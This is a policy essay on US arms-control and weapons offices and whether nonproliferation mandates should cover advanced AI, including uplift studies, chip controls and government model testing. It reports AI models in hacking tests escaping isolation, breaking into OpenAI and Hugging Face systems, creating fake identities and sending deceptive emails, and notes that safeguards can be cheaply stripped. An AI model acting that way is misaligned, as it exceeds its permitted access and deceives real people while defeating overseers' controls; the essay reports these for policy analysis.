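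The Obama administration moved several offices out of the merged bureau in 2010. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to combine the two remaining arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that current and former officials expected this to reduce the government's capacity. They expected fewer senior people to handle the work and the under secretary to have less time for it, because the plan also gave the under secretary counterterrorism and narcotics bureaus to oversee. They also worried that cuts and retirements would remove specialists whom senior officials rely on.

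Schwartz and Wier, two former deputy assistant secretaries of state, defended the merger in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025). They argued that having one assistant secretary instead of two would do no harm, and that the real obstacle to arms control was that Russia and China didn't want it. The old division was also hard to explain, since both bureaus had offices for biological weapons. They thought the larger portfolio would make the under secretary more influential, because a country that wanted help against drug cartels, for example, would have a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation too. State's regional officials had often ignored the under secretary's office. Schwartz and Wier suspect that a stronger office might have stopped the Biden administration from removing export restrictions on three Indian nuclear organisations that India had not opened to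 international inspectors.

Schwartz and Wier disagree with the critics less than it seems. They were also alarmed by the planned staff cuts, and thought money and people would matter far more than the number of bureaus. They wanted a bigger staff for the under secretary, who had the smallest staff of any policy under secretary in the department. They and the critics disagree about whether a broader job makes an official more powerful or just busier, and it could easily do both.

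The State Department has since completed the merger, creating the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno's count of new nuclear cooperation agreements is only weak evidence that the merger worked, because governments often negotiate such agreements for years.

State had already struggled to create an office for new technology. In June 2019 it told Congress that it wanted a bureau for cybersecurity and emerging technologies, including AI, with 80 employees. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee objected that the plan neglected economic interests and internet freedom (Bugos, 2021, *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau*). GAO found that State hadn't involved other agencies in its planning, which risked duplicating their work. The secretary of state approved the bureau anyway in January 2021, two weeks before leaving office, and the next secretary put it under review.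 Nearly two years after the first announcement, the bureau still didn't exist. State tried again in the 2025 plan with a Bureau of Emerging Threats.

### The coordinator Congress wanted

In 2007 Congress tried to put one person in charge of coordination. A law carrying out 9/11 Commission recommendations created a White House coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm.

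President Bush never nominated anybody for the post Congress had designed. In 2009, President Obama gave Gary Samore a very similar job on the National Security Council staff, which didn't require Senate confirmation. For several years, then, somebody did much of the work Congress had in mind, though in a different post. A president has good reason to prefer this arrangement, since a White House adviser can speak candidly and doesn't normally have to testify to Congress. But the next president can also drop the job without anyone's approval.

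Congress can create and fund a post like this, but it can't make a president listen to the person who holds it. The White House pandemic office, which has lost its staff, is a more recent example of the same problem.

### The life of Homeland Security's weapons office

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in the Department of Homeland Security is the most useful case for AI, because it studied AI before it closed. Congress created it on 21 December 2018 by merging the department's nuclear detection office with most of its health office, so that a single office would handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. An assistant secretary would lead it and be the secretary's principal adviser on those threats.

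The statute, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* in the U.S. Code, also required the assistant secretary to coordinate the department's efforts but gave the position no authority over any other agency's staff, money or operations. If the border agency disliked the office's advice, only the secretary could overrule the agency. The office did have its own money, which it used to buy more than 36,000 personal radiation detectors between 2020 and 2024 for other parts of the department and for local police and emergency crews. It also ran BioWatch, which tests the air for certain biological agents in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

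Congress had authorized the office for only five years. Early on, the office had frequent leadership changes and poor morale, and it was just starting to recover as the deadline approached. The House passed an extension in 2023, but the termination date passed that December without a lasting renewal. Congress kept funding the office through successive spending laws.

In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024), the office's head, told a House subcommittee that uncertainty about the office's future had driven staff away. Between October 2023 and February 2024 the office lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the total, and half of them left in December. Callahan was asking Congress to renew the office, so he had reason to stress the damage. But the timing fits his explanation well, and people with rare technical skills can usually find more secure jobs.

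During these same months the office was writing a report on AI. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had told Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. The office finished its report on chemical and biological threats in April 2024, and the department published it later. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office found that AI companies took differing approaches to safety and had uneven access to people who understood chemical and biological weapons. It also found gaps in existing chemical and biological security rules and no overall legal framework for overseeing AI development.

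The office's practical recommendations included keeping especially sensitive data, such as genetic sequences that make a pathogen more harmful, out of public databases that developers might use to train models. It also wanted standards for deciding when a model's answer was unacceptably dangerous, and a common way for outsiders to test models before release. It proposed that testers who passed background checks or got security clearances learn about particular materials and ways of spreading them. It also suggested finer-grained rules for releasing source code and model weights.

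Callahan told FedScoop that the leading developers wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." A government office with weapons expertise could help them, but it couldn't require companies to follow its recommendations. Some of those recommendations also needed a lot more work. FedScoop found it unclear, for example, what the proposed standards for dangerous answers would involve.

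The second Trump administration proposed dismantling the office, and Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The change became law on 30 April 2026 in the *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026). For years Congress had barred the Department of Homeland Security from using a general power in its founding statute to reorganise itself. Section 513 of the new law keeps the ban but lets the department move all of this office's functions elsewhere, as long as it follows a table in the accompanying explanation.

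That table appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. Added up by recipient, the transfers look like this:

| Recipient | What it received | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training, grants to cities for radiation detection, biological support | 216.7 |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, tracking of disease outbreaks | 57.2 |
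| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics, new detectors | 54.4 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors for vehicles and cargo, handheld detectors | 42.1 |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Portable detectors | 4.6 |

The total is about $375 million, compared with the $418 million the Biden administration had requested for the office for fiscal 2025, so most of the money remains. The table doesn't list work on AI. That work would most likely fall to the staff who assess CBRN risks, who are now in the department's policy office, but nothing in the table requires them to continue it.

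The Senate Appropriations Committee document also directs the secretary to appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate work on the subject across the department, and to brief Congress within 90 days on how to avoid any "degradation" of the old office's functions. It doesn't explain why Congress wanted the office closed.

*DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle 2026), a blog post by a writer on chemical security, gives the best case for parts of the change. Customs officers work at the border crossings, so their agency may as well be responsible for the radiation monitors there. FEMA already runs much of the department's training and could probably take on a bit more at lower cost. But Coyle expects work on weapons of mass destruction to lose influence now that a civil servant has replaced an assistant secretary appointed by the president. Coyle also wants Congress to rewrite the 2018 statute,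 which still describes an office that no longer exists.

In *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, Callahan argued against closing the office, mainly because of the relationships it had built. Seattle officials said the local BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and Callahan credits the Seattle group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. This is a good reason to keep the committees but a weaker one to keep the office, since FEMA could hold the same meetings.

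Callahan's argument about expertise is stronger. In *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026), Callahan wrote that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own knowledge. The White House seems to have reached a similar view about biology, since The Philadelphia Inquirer describes it as trying to repair the effects of its own staff cuts. Buying back a radiation monitor is simple, but finding another chemist who has worked with intelligence reports for years and learned to test language models could take a long time.

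### What the cases support

Merging two offices can make sense if outsiders can't see why they are separate. But the State mergers suggest that the benefits are modest and that the problems come early, when people are competing for jobs and don't know whom to ask for a decision. Some of those problems look avoidable. According to the Arms Control Association article, waiting two or three months to open the 2005 bureau would have allowed a decent transition. State could have used that time to write down who was responsible for what and to put career officials on the panel.

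Dividing a closed office's tasks among other agencies works best for tasks that one of them already mostly does, such as screening cargo. It is riskier for tasks that no agency would take up unprompted. For example, assessing how AI changes the threat from nerve agents requires chemists, intelligence analysts and people who understand AI models, and the office that inherits this work will have more urgent things to do on most days. If Congress wants the work to continue after a closure, it should probably name the agency responsible and set aside money for it.

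A coordinator needs a way to make busy agencies cooperate. Samore could work through the White House, and Homeland Security's assistant secretary could at least offer equipment and grants. The department's new coordinator will have a lower rank and much less to offer, because the programmes are now spread among seven recipients. The coordinator could still succeed if the secretary takes a personal interest, but relying on that is risky.

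The experience of 2023 also shows the risk of giving an office an expiry date. The date is a reasonable way to make Congress reconsider an office that may have outlived its purpose, but Congress didn't really reconsider this one in 2023, and the uncertainty drove people out anyway. An AI office would be at least as vulnerable to losing staff, because its best employees could leave for companies that pay several times as much.

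These lessons are tentative because there are only a handful of cases, all American, and the changes often came together with budget cuts or political fights that could explain the results equally well. Auditors and journalists also pay more attention to reorganisations that go wrong, so successful ones could easily be missing from the record. The cases provide decent evidence about morale, staffing and confusion, but none shows whether a different arrangement would have stopped a particular weapon or smuggler.

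## Should nonproliferation mandates be extended to advanced AI

The argument for putting nonproliferation offices to work on AI has four premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause mass-casualty harm, or help somebody cause it.
2. The more widely AI spreads, the more likely that harm becomes.
3. Governments can slow the spread at an acceptable cost.
4. Existing nonproliferation offices have skills, secrets and powers that carry over.

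If either of the first two claims is false, government has no job to assign. If the third is false, nobody can do the job, and if only the fourth is false, some other office should do it. Public debate is mostly about the third. Toner, a critic of AI nonproliferation, accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that governments aren't currently set up to stop them reliably.

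### How much AI helps someone make a weapon

The best evidence comes from uplift studies in biology. Their results depend heavily on whether participants did written or hands-on tasks.

In a test of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The groups were small, and drafting a plan is much less than acquiring a weapon, but Anthropic took the result seriously enough to release the model under stricter protections than its earlier models.

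Researchers from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a larger study in early 2026. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Experts without AI had attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. About nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

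In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the likelihood of success to a 2.6-fold increase.

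AI clearly helped novices with written biology tasks, but it's uncertain whether it helped them in the laboratory. The laboratory result is the most relevant to a real attack but also the most likely to be out of date, because participants used models from mid-2025 and the models of late 2026 are much better. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, such as the graduate student in the first section, who might already have the manual skills and lack only the advice.

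*AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This is a sensible precaution, but it is much weaker evidence of risk than showing that the models do help novices make such weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that both developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, though such an attack was still hypothetical at the time.

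AI probably matters least for nuclear weapons, because it cannot supply enriched uranium. Hackers, however, have already used it. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The same skills could be used to attack a hospital or a power grid, which, unlike breaching a bank, could kill people. It would be strange to wait for such an attack before accepting the first premise.

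### Whether wider spread adds to the danger

Wider access to a dangerous tool should lead to more attacks, other things being equal, but publishing an AI model's weights doesn't give many would-be attackers their first access to AI. Anyone with a payment card can already use most leading models through their developers' websites. Publishing the weights gives attackers a copy free of the developer's safeguards and oversight. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing, which a small terrorist group could afford.

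Wider spread of advanced AI may also cause more accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that AI lets more people attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. GovAI also notes that laboratory accidents are frequent, though usually less serious than deliberate attacks. An office that looks for terrorists would tend to overlook a well-meaning hobbyist with a badly sealed cabinet. The best remedies are training and inspections, which are closer to the work of the select agent programme than to that of an intelligence agency.

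Limiting AI to a few developers also creates risks. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares this concentration to the years when most computers ran Microsoft Windows and one worm could infect a large share of them. If thousands of hospitals and utilities relied on the same two or three models, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it at many of them.

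A model can also do damage before it spreads. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of the company's models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A rule about who may receive a model would not have prevented this. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that some of the most serious future risks may come from companies' internal use of AI, which controls on release don't cover.

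The second premise therefore holds for people who want to build a weapon or break into a hospital. It describes AI risk as a whole less well, so an office that handled only proliferation would miss part of the problem.

The nonproliferation argument also applies differently to rival governments. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and a better Chinese AI model doesn't obviously make a terrorist attack more likely unless somebody publishes or steals it. Americans may have good military and economic reasons to want China's AI to lag behind, but those reasons are separate from nonproliferation and call for different measures.

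### Uranium, chips and weights

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, published the best-known case for AI nonproliferation in 2025. Their plan targeted terrorists and other rogue actors. They addressed rivalry between great powers separately, through a form of deterrence in which each country would sabotage another's attempt to dominate AI.

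As Toner summarises it, the plan has three parts. Governments would track who has advanced AI chips. Developers would secure the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and build in safeguards to make those models less helpful to attackers.

The three parts support each other. A terrorist group can't train a frontier model, so it needs somebody else's. If the few organisations that can train one keep its weights secure and its safeguards working, the group has to settle for a less capable one. The plan is worth having even if it's imperfect. Nuclear smuggling never stopped completely, but the obstacles made it slow, expensive and risky, and few groups have tried to build a bomb.

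Whether this works for AI depends on how much the things to be controlled resemble bomb material:

| | Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | A few governments | A few companies | A growing number of companies in several countries |
| Can a holder copy them? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can inspectors find them? | Often, from radiation and records | In a large data centre, yes; in a basement, hardly | Hardly |
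| What one loss gives away | Material for a limited number of bombs | Limited computing power | As many copies as the thief wants |
| How much an attacker needs | Roughly the same as decades ago | Less every year for a given ability | One copy |

The second-to-last row shows why a single failure matters much more for model weights than for nuclear material. If a smuggler steals a few kilograms of plutonium, the guards at every other site are still useful, but once a thief publishes a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies is pointless.

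Toner's main objection is that the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. The danger from a terrorist depends on a fixed level of AI ability. A model good enough to help a novice make a deadly virus remains good enough after better models appear.

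Toner illustrates the effect on enforcement by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Advanced chips are a choke point for training frontier models, much as uranium enrichment is for building nuclear bombs. Training one model can take hundreds of thousands of chips, few companies can make them, and a building that holds so many is hard to hide. Toner agrees that export controls on chips can realistically limit how many organisations train frontier models. But the controls can't stop somebody from running an existing model on eight chips in a basement. Controls on uranium enrichment don't have this gap, because every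 new bomb needs its own enriched material.

Even for frontier models, controlling chips is a less reliable way to limit proliferation than controlling enrichment is for nuclear weapons. A developer short of chips can make up some of the difference by distilling a rival's model, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* predicts that as capable models spread, who has computing power will matter less and the security of the systems that use those models will matter more. That seems right for criminals, but chips still matter a great deal for a government that wants to train the next frontier model.

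### Chinese models that anyone can download

The third premise's most practical difficulty is that Chinese companies publish strong models and no American office can order them to stop. The seven-month House investigation that began in April 2026 found that American companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the House report's examples. The companies used the models for customer service, programming and inventory.

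The committees' chairmen compare this with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress heard in 2012 that Huawei's equipment endangered American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI could be harder to remove than radios, which technicians can find on a mast, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose customers never learn where the model came from.

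Zhipu is the most awkward example for supporters of control. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans generally can't supply without a licence. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete hacking programs about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, rated the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it didn't stop the company from releasing the model.

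NIST's rating supports the claims of the rival developer and the two politicians critical of China, though all three have reasons to stress the threat. British tests earlier in 2026 also found open-weight models only months behind the frontier at hacking. The gap is probably wider for other skills. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China about seven to eight months behind the American frontier overall.

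The report's 12 recommendations also show how far Washington is from a pure nonproliferation policy. Some would slow the spread of advanced AI, for example by punishing firms that extract abilities from American models. Others would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which protects the people who would have used them but doesn't stop a criminal from downloading one. And the committees want an American open-weight initiative to compete with China's, which would increase the supply of capable models that anyone can copy. The initiative may well be good policy, since an American developer can at least test a model before publishing it, but an office ordered to prevent the spread of AI would have to oppose it.

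The Chinese government might itself restrict access to the country's most advanced models. Officials have reportedly considered limiting foreign access, and some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. China also has its own reasons to fear terrorists and criminals with AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether the two governments could coordinate against these groups. For now, any American plan should assume that everyone will have access to a model roughly as capable as last year's best.

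### What delay costs and what it buys

Nuclear nonproliferation involved an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most of that burden fell on governments and a fairly small nuclear industry, whereas strict controls on AI would also burden the pharmacies, banks and delivery companies that use it every day. Lawfare's article warns that licensing could stifle American developers as they compete with China, and that a review with unknown standards might reward a company for good relations with the government more than for safety.

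Toner still favours some control, because keeping a new model private for a while lengthens the "adaptation buffer". Governments could use the time to tighten screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power companies rework their security. OpenAI, which would profit from selling AI to defenders, makes a similar argument about hacking, saying that AI gives defenders a brief advantage.

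A year before Toner, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made the general case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems get built and who receives them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

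Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly reply that the preparation isn't happening fast enough. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known viruses had already begun, since OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. More than a year later, the US government still hadn't replaced its policy on screening DNA orders. Kapoor and colleagues themselves make it a central claim that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which also makes it harder to rely on resilience. Hospitals and water companies that are slow to adopt AI will probably be slow to defend against it too.

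Kapoor and colleagues could answer that attackers are also people who face delays, as the laboratory trial suggests. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Toner doesn't promise success either, and is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive at once.

Supporters and critics of nonproliferation disagree less than their slogans would lead readers to think. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. Some are at least as worried about AI escaping human control, and Toner has much less faith in adaptation as a response to that danger. The two sides mainly disagree about controls meant to last indefinitely, and on that question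 the critics have the better argument. Governments can probably delay proliferation by months, and sometimes by a year or more, with acceptable tradeoffs. An office responsible for that delay should therefore be judged partly on what others accomplish in the extra time.

### What the existing offices could bring

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated in Washington that November, gives the most ambitious defence of the fourth premise. It is unsigned, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. It would treat AI the way the United States treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens.

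The government would first write a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to models and buildings. They would check security while a model was being built, but would have no say over the model's opinions or the company's business decisions. Defence contractors would face penalties for hiding serious risks in military AI.

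Putting the strictest rules on the few most dangerous models and leaving ordinary software alone is a stronger idea than a simple ban on spreading AI. Examiners inside a company could also catch problems that border controls would miss, such as OpenAI's escaped test models.

However, advanced AI resembles older hazards less than it first appears to. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could reach. Inspectors can measure that material, but they have no comparable way to measure a model's knowledge of viruses, and a model that passes a test may be able to do much more a few months later if someone connects it to better tools. Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, are a closer match because they rest on expert judgement about an organism and what a laboratory plans to do with it. But they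 cover how people handle organisms inside a building and have no equivalent for a model that anyone in the world can download. The examiners would also have no presence at foreign developers such as China's Zhipu.

The weapons offices would also be hard to replace when deciding what belongs at the top of a scale. Their scientists know which steps earlier weapons programmes failed at, and much of that knowledge is secret for good reason. A company can hire excellent biologists, but it can't easily find out whether its model's output explains something that a foreign programme failed to discover in ten years. The offices also have files on smugglers and front companies, and partners abroad who are used to receiving warnings from them.

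Nonproliferation offices know less about AI than about weapons. Bajema wrote in 2024 that, until recently, people in the field commonly believed AI had little to do with the physical work of making weapons because it was a digital technology. Policymakers and diplomats were often confused about what AI could and couldn't do. Training can fix some of this, and a chemist can learn to test a chatbot faster than a programmer can learn thirty years of weapons history. But an office given the job won't be competent at it immediately.

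Private ownership is harder to address by training staff. Companies own the models, employ most of the people who understand them and, as Herzog and colleagues note, usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Nonproliferation offices have some experience regulating private firms through export licences and laboratory inspections, but those firms mostly sell equipment whose function the government already understands. With AI, the regulator would often have to ask the company what its product can do.

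Nonproliferation offices are also slow. Five months after Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview, a free Chinese model was reported to have reached a similar level at hacking. A disputed export licence could take the full 90 days allowed, more than half that time, and a treaty can take years. Experience with treaties is still useful, partly as a warning, because an agreement on AI models would probably be about as hard to verify as the biological weapons treaty.

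The International Center for Law & Economics expects much of the daily work on AI misuse to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nonproliferation, with constant monitoring, quick repairs and efforts to keep losses small. People who fight bank fraud accept that some of it will succeed, but people who guard plutonium can't and shouldn't accept that some will be stolen.

### Two risks, two answers

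The argument is much stronger for AI-assisted weapons proliferation than for the spread of AI capability. An office that tries to keep biological weapons away from terrorists should be concerned with any advice that helps them, whether it comes from a textbook, a corrupt scientist or a chatbot. Covering chatbots would change the office's methods but not its purpose. The third premise is also less of an obstacle for weapons proliferation, because controls on materials and equipment still work after a model is widely available.

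The third premise holds for the spread of AI capability only in the short term, and the fourth mostly fails because weapons scientists have little to offer against theft or distillation. Parts of the older system are still useful, particularly export licensing for chips and sanctions on firms that steal or copy models. These tools are suitable because they apply to companies and trade in general, so Congress could assign them to this work without treating AI models as weapons.

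The wording of a mandate affects what an office can do when a dangerous AI model is released. Suppose Congress told a biological weapons office to prevent the spread of such models. The office would fail the next time a Chinese company published one, and it could do little except ask for stronger powers over Americans. If Congress instead told the office to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, it could respond the same day by testing the new model, warning companies that sell DNA about what customers might now attempt, and telling hospitals what to look for.

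Hacking would fit badly into an extended nonproliferation mandate. Criminals have most clearly used AI to cause serious harm through hacking, but the existing mandates traditionally cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the offices that handle those weapons can teach a bank or a power company little about defending against hackers. If Congress added "and AI" to these mandates, each office could reasonably assume that hacking was another office's job. Gaps like this are one reason some people want a new agency, as the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed in a 2024 report that the State Department commissioned.

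## Who should test models for weapons-related capabilities

An office responsible for keeping people from using AI to make weapons has to know which models would help them do it. In late 2026, several US agencies were testing models for this capability under separate arrangements that covered different dangers. Congress or the president could give all the testing to one agency or choose one to coordinate the others.

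### What a tester needs

Testers need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because attackers may get around them. They also need it before release, while the company can still change it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials told developers in August 2026 to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing this late makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to fix any problems.

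The testing body also needs staff who know the subject, including its classified parts, because a model's instructions for growing a virus can look convincing but fail in the lab.

Secure computers matter partly because an unreleased model is worth stealing and a test can itself do harm. In July 2026 Britain's AISI ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had internet access, and some safeguards were switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, but didn't fully understand why the models had strayed from the test. AISI is an experienced tester, so new testers should expect similar problems.

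Developers also have to trust the tester, since no federal law requires them to hand over a model before release. A company that fears leaks, or thinks officials will use the results against it, can send a weaker version or nothing.

None of the main candidates is strong on every count:

| | Early access | Subject experts | Secret threat knowledge | Secure computers | Developers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
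| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Agreements with five leading US developers | Strong on AI; borrows weapons experts | Mostly through other agencies | Can test in classified settings | Fairly good, built since 2024 |
| NNSA and the national laboratories | By arrangement with a developer | Best on nuclear weapons; some chemists and biologists | Best on nuclear weapons | Yes, up to top secret | Good with Anthropic; less clear with others |
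| National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary programme since August 2026 | Best on hacking | Best on hacking | Yes | Uncertain, especially for foreign firms |
| Health agencies | None of their own | Strong on disease | Limited | Limited | Little record |

### The Commerce Department's centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the widest access. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

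CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

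CAISI's staff know how to test AI models, but they need other agencies for much of the weapons expertise. In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to bring these agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. Together they were to develop tests, assess risks and run exercises in which experts try to make models misbehave. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as hacking.

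The task force survived the change of president, and NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies in May 2026. That is a good sign, but outsiders can't tell from a membership list whether agencies send their best people or just attend meetings. Finding out has become harder because CAISI has since stopped publishing most of its work.

The clearest public evidence of testing for chemical risk came in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The government chose the subject. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks about processes that could make either useful or dangerous substances.

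Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model labelled a question as dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But a set of questions measures uplift only indirectly, so a chemist still has to judge whether a score of 67% is cause for concern.

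The health agencies could help with the equivalent decision in biology. The CDC already regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and NIH was part of the task force from the start. Their scientists would make good advisers on a biology test, but the agencies have no obvious advantage in storing an unreleased model or finding out what it can do.

### Why nuclear testing is different

An AI company can hire virologists and chemists and do much of the biological and chemical testing itself, but it can't do the same for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it, even if a private person worked it out alone. A company can ask its model how to build a bomb, but it can't lawfully obtain the secret facts it would need to check the answer. If the answer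 is right, employees who share it could be breaking the law without knowing it.

It is uncertain how far courts would enforce this rule against private people, and few companies would want to become a test case. In 1979, the government used the rule to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can assess models for nuclear weapons-related capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, its counterterrorism programme studies how AI affects nuclear threats, partly through red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*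 (2024) reports that Anthropic thought this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment.

After a year of these tests, the two organisations built a safeguard together. NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a secrecy level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial conversations and NNSA confirmed which ones were harmful. The two could therefore work together without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic showing the government its customers' messages.

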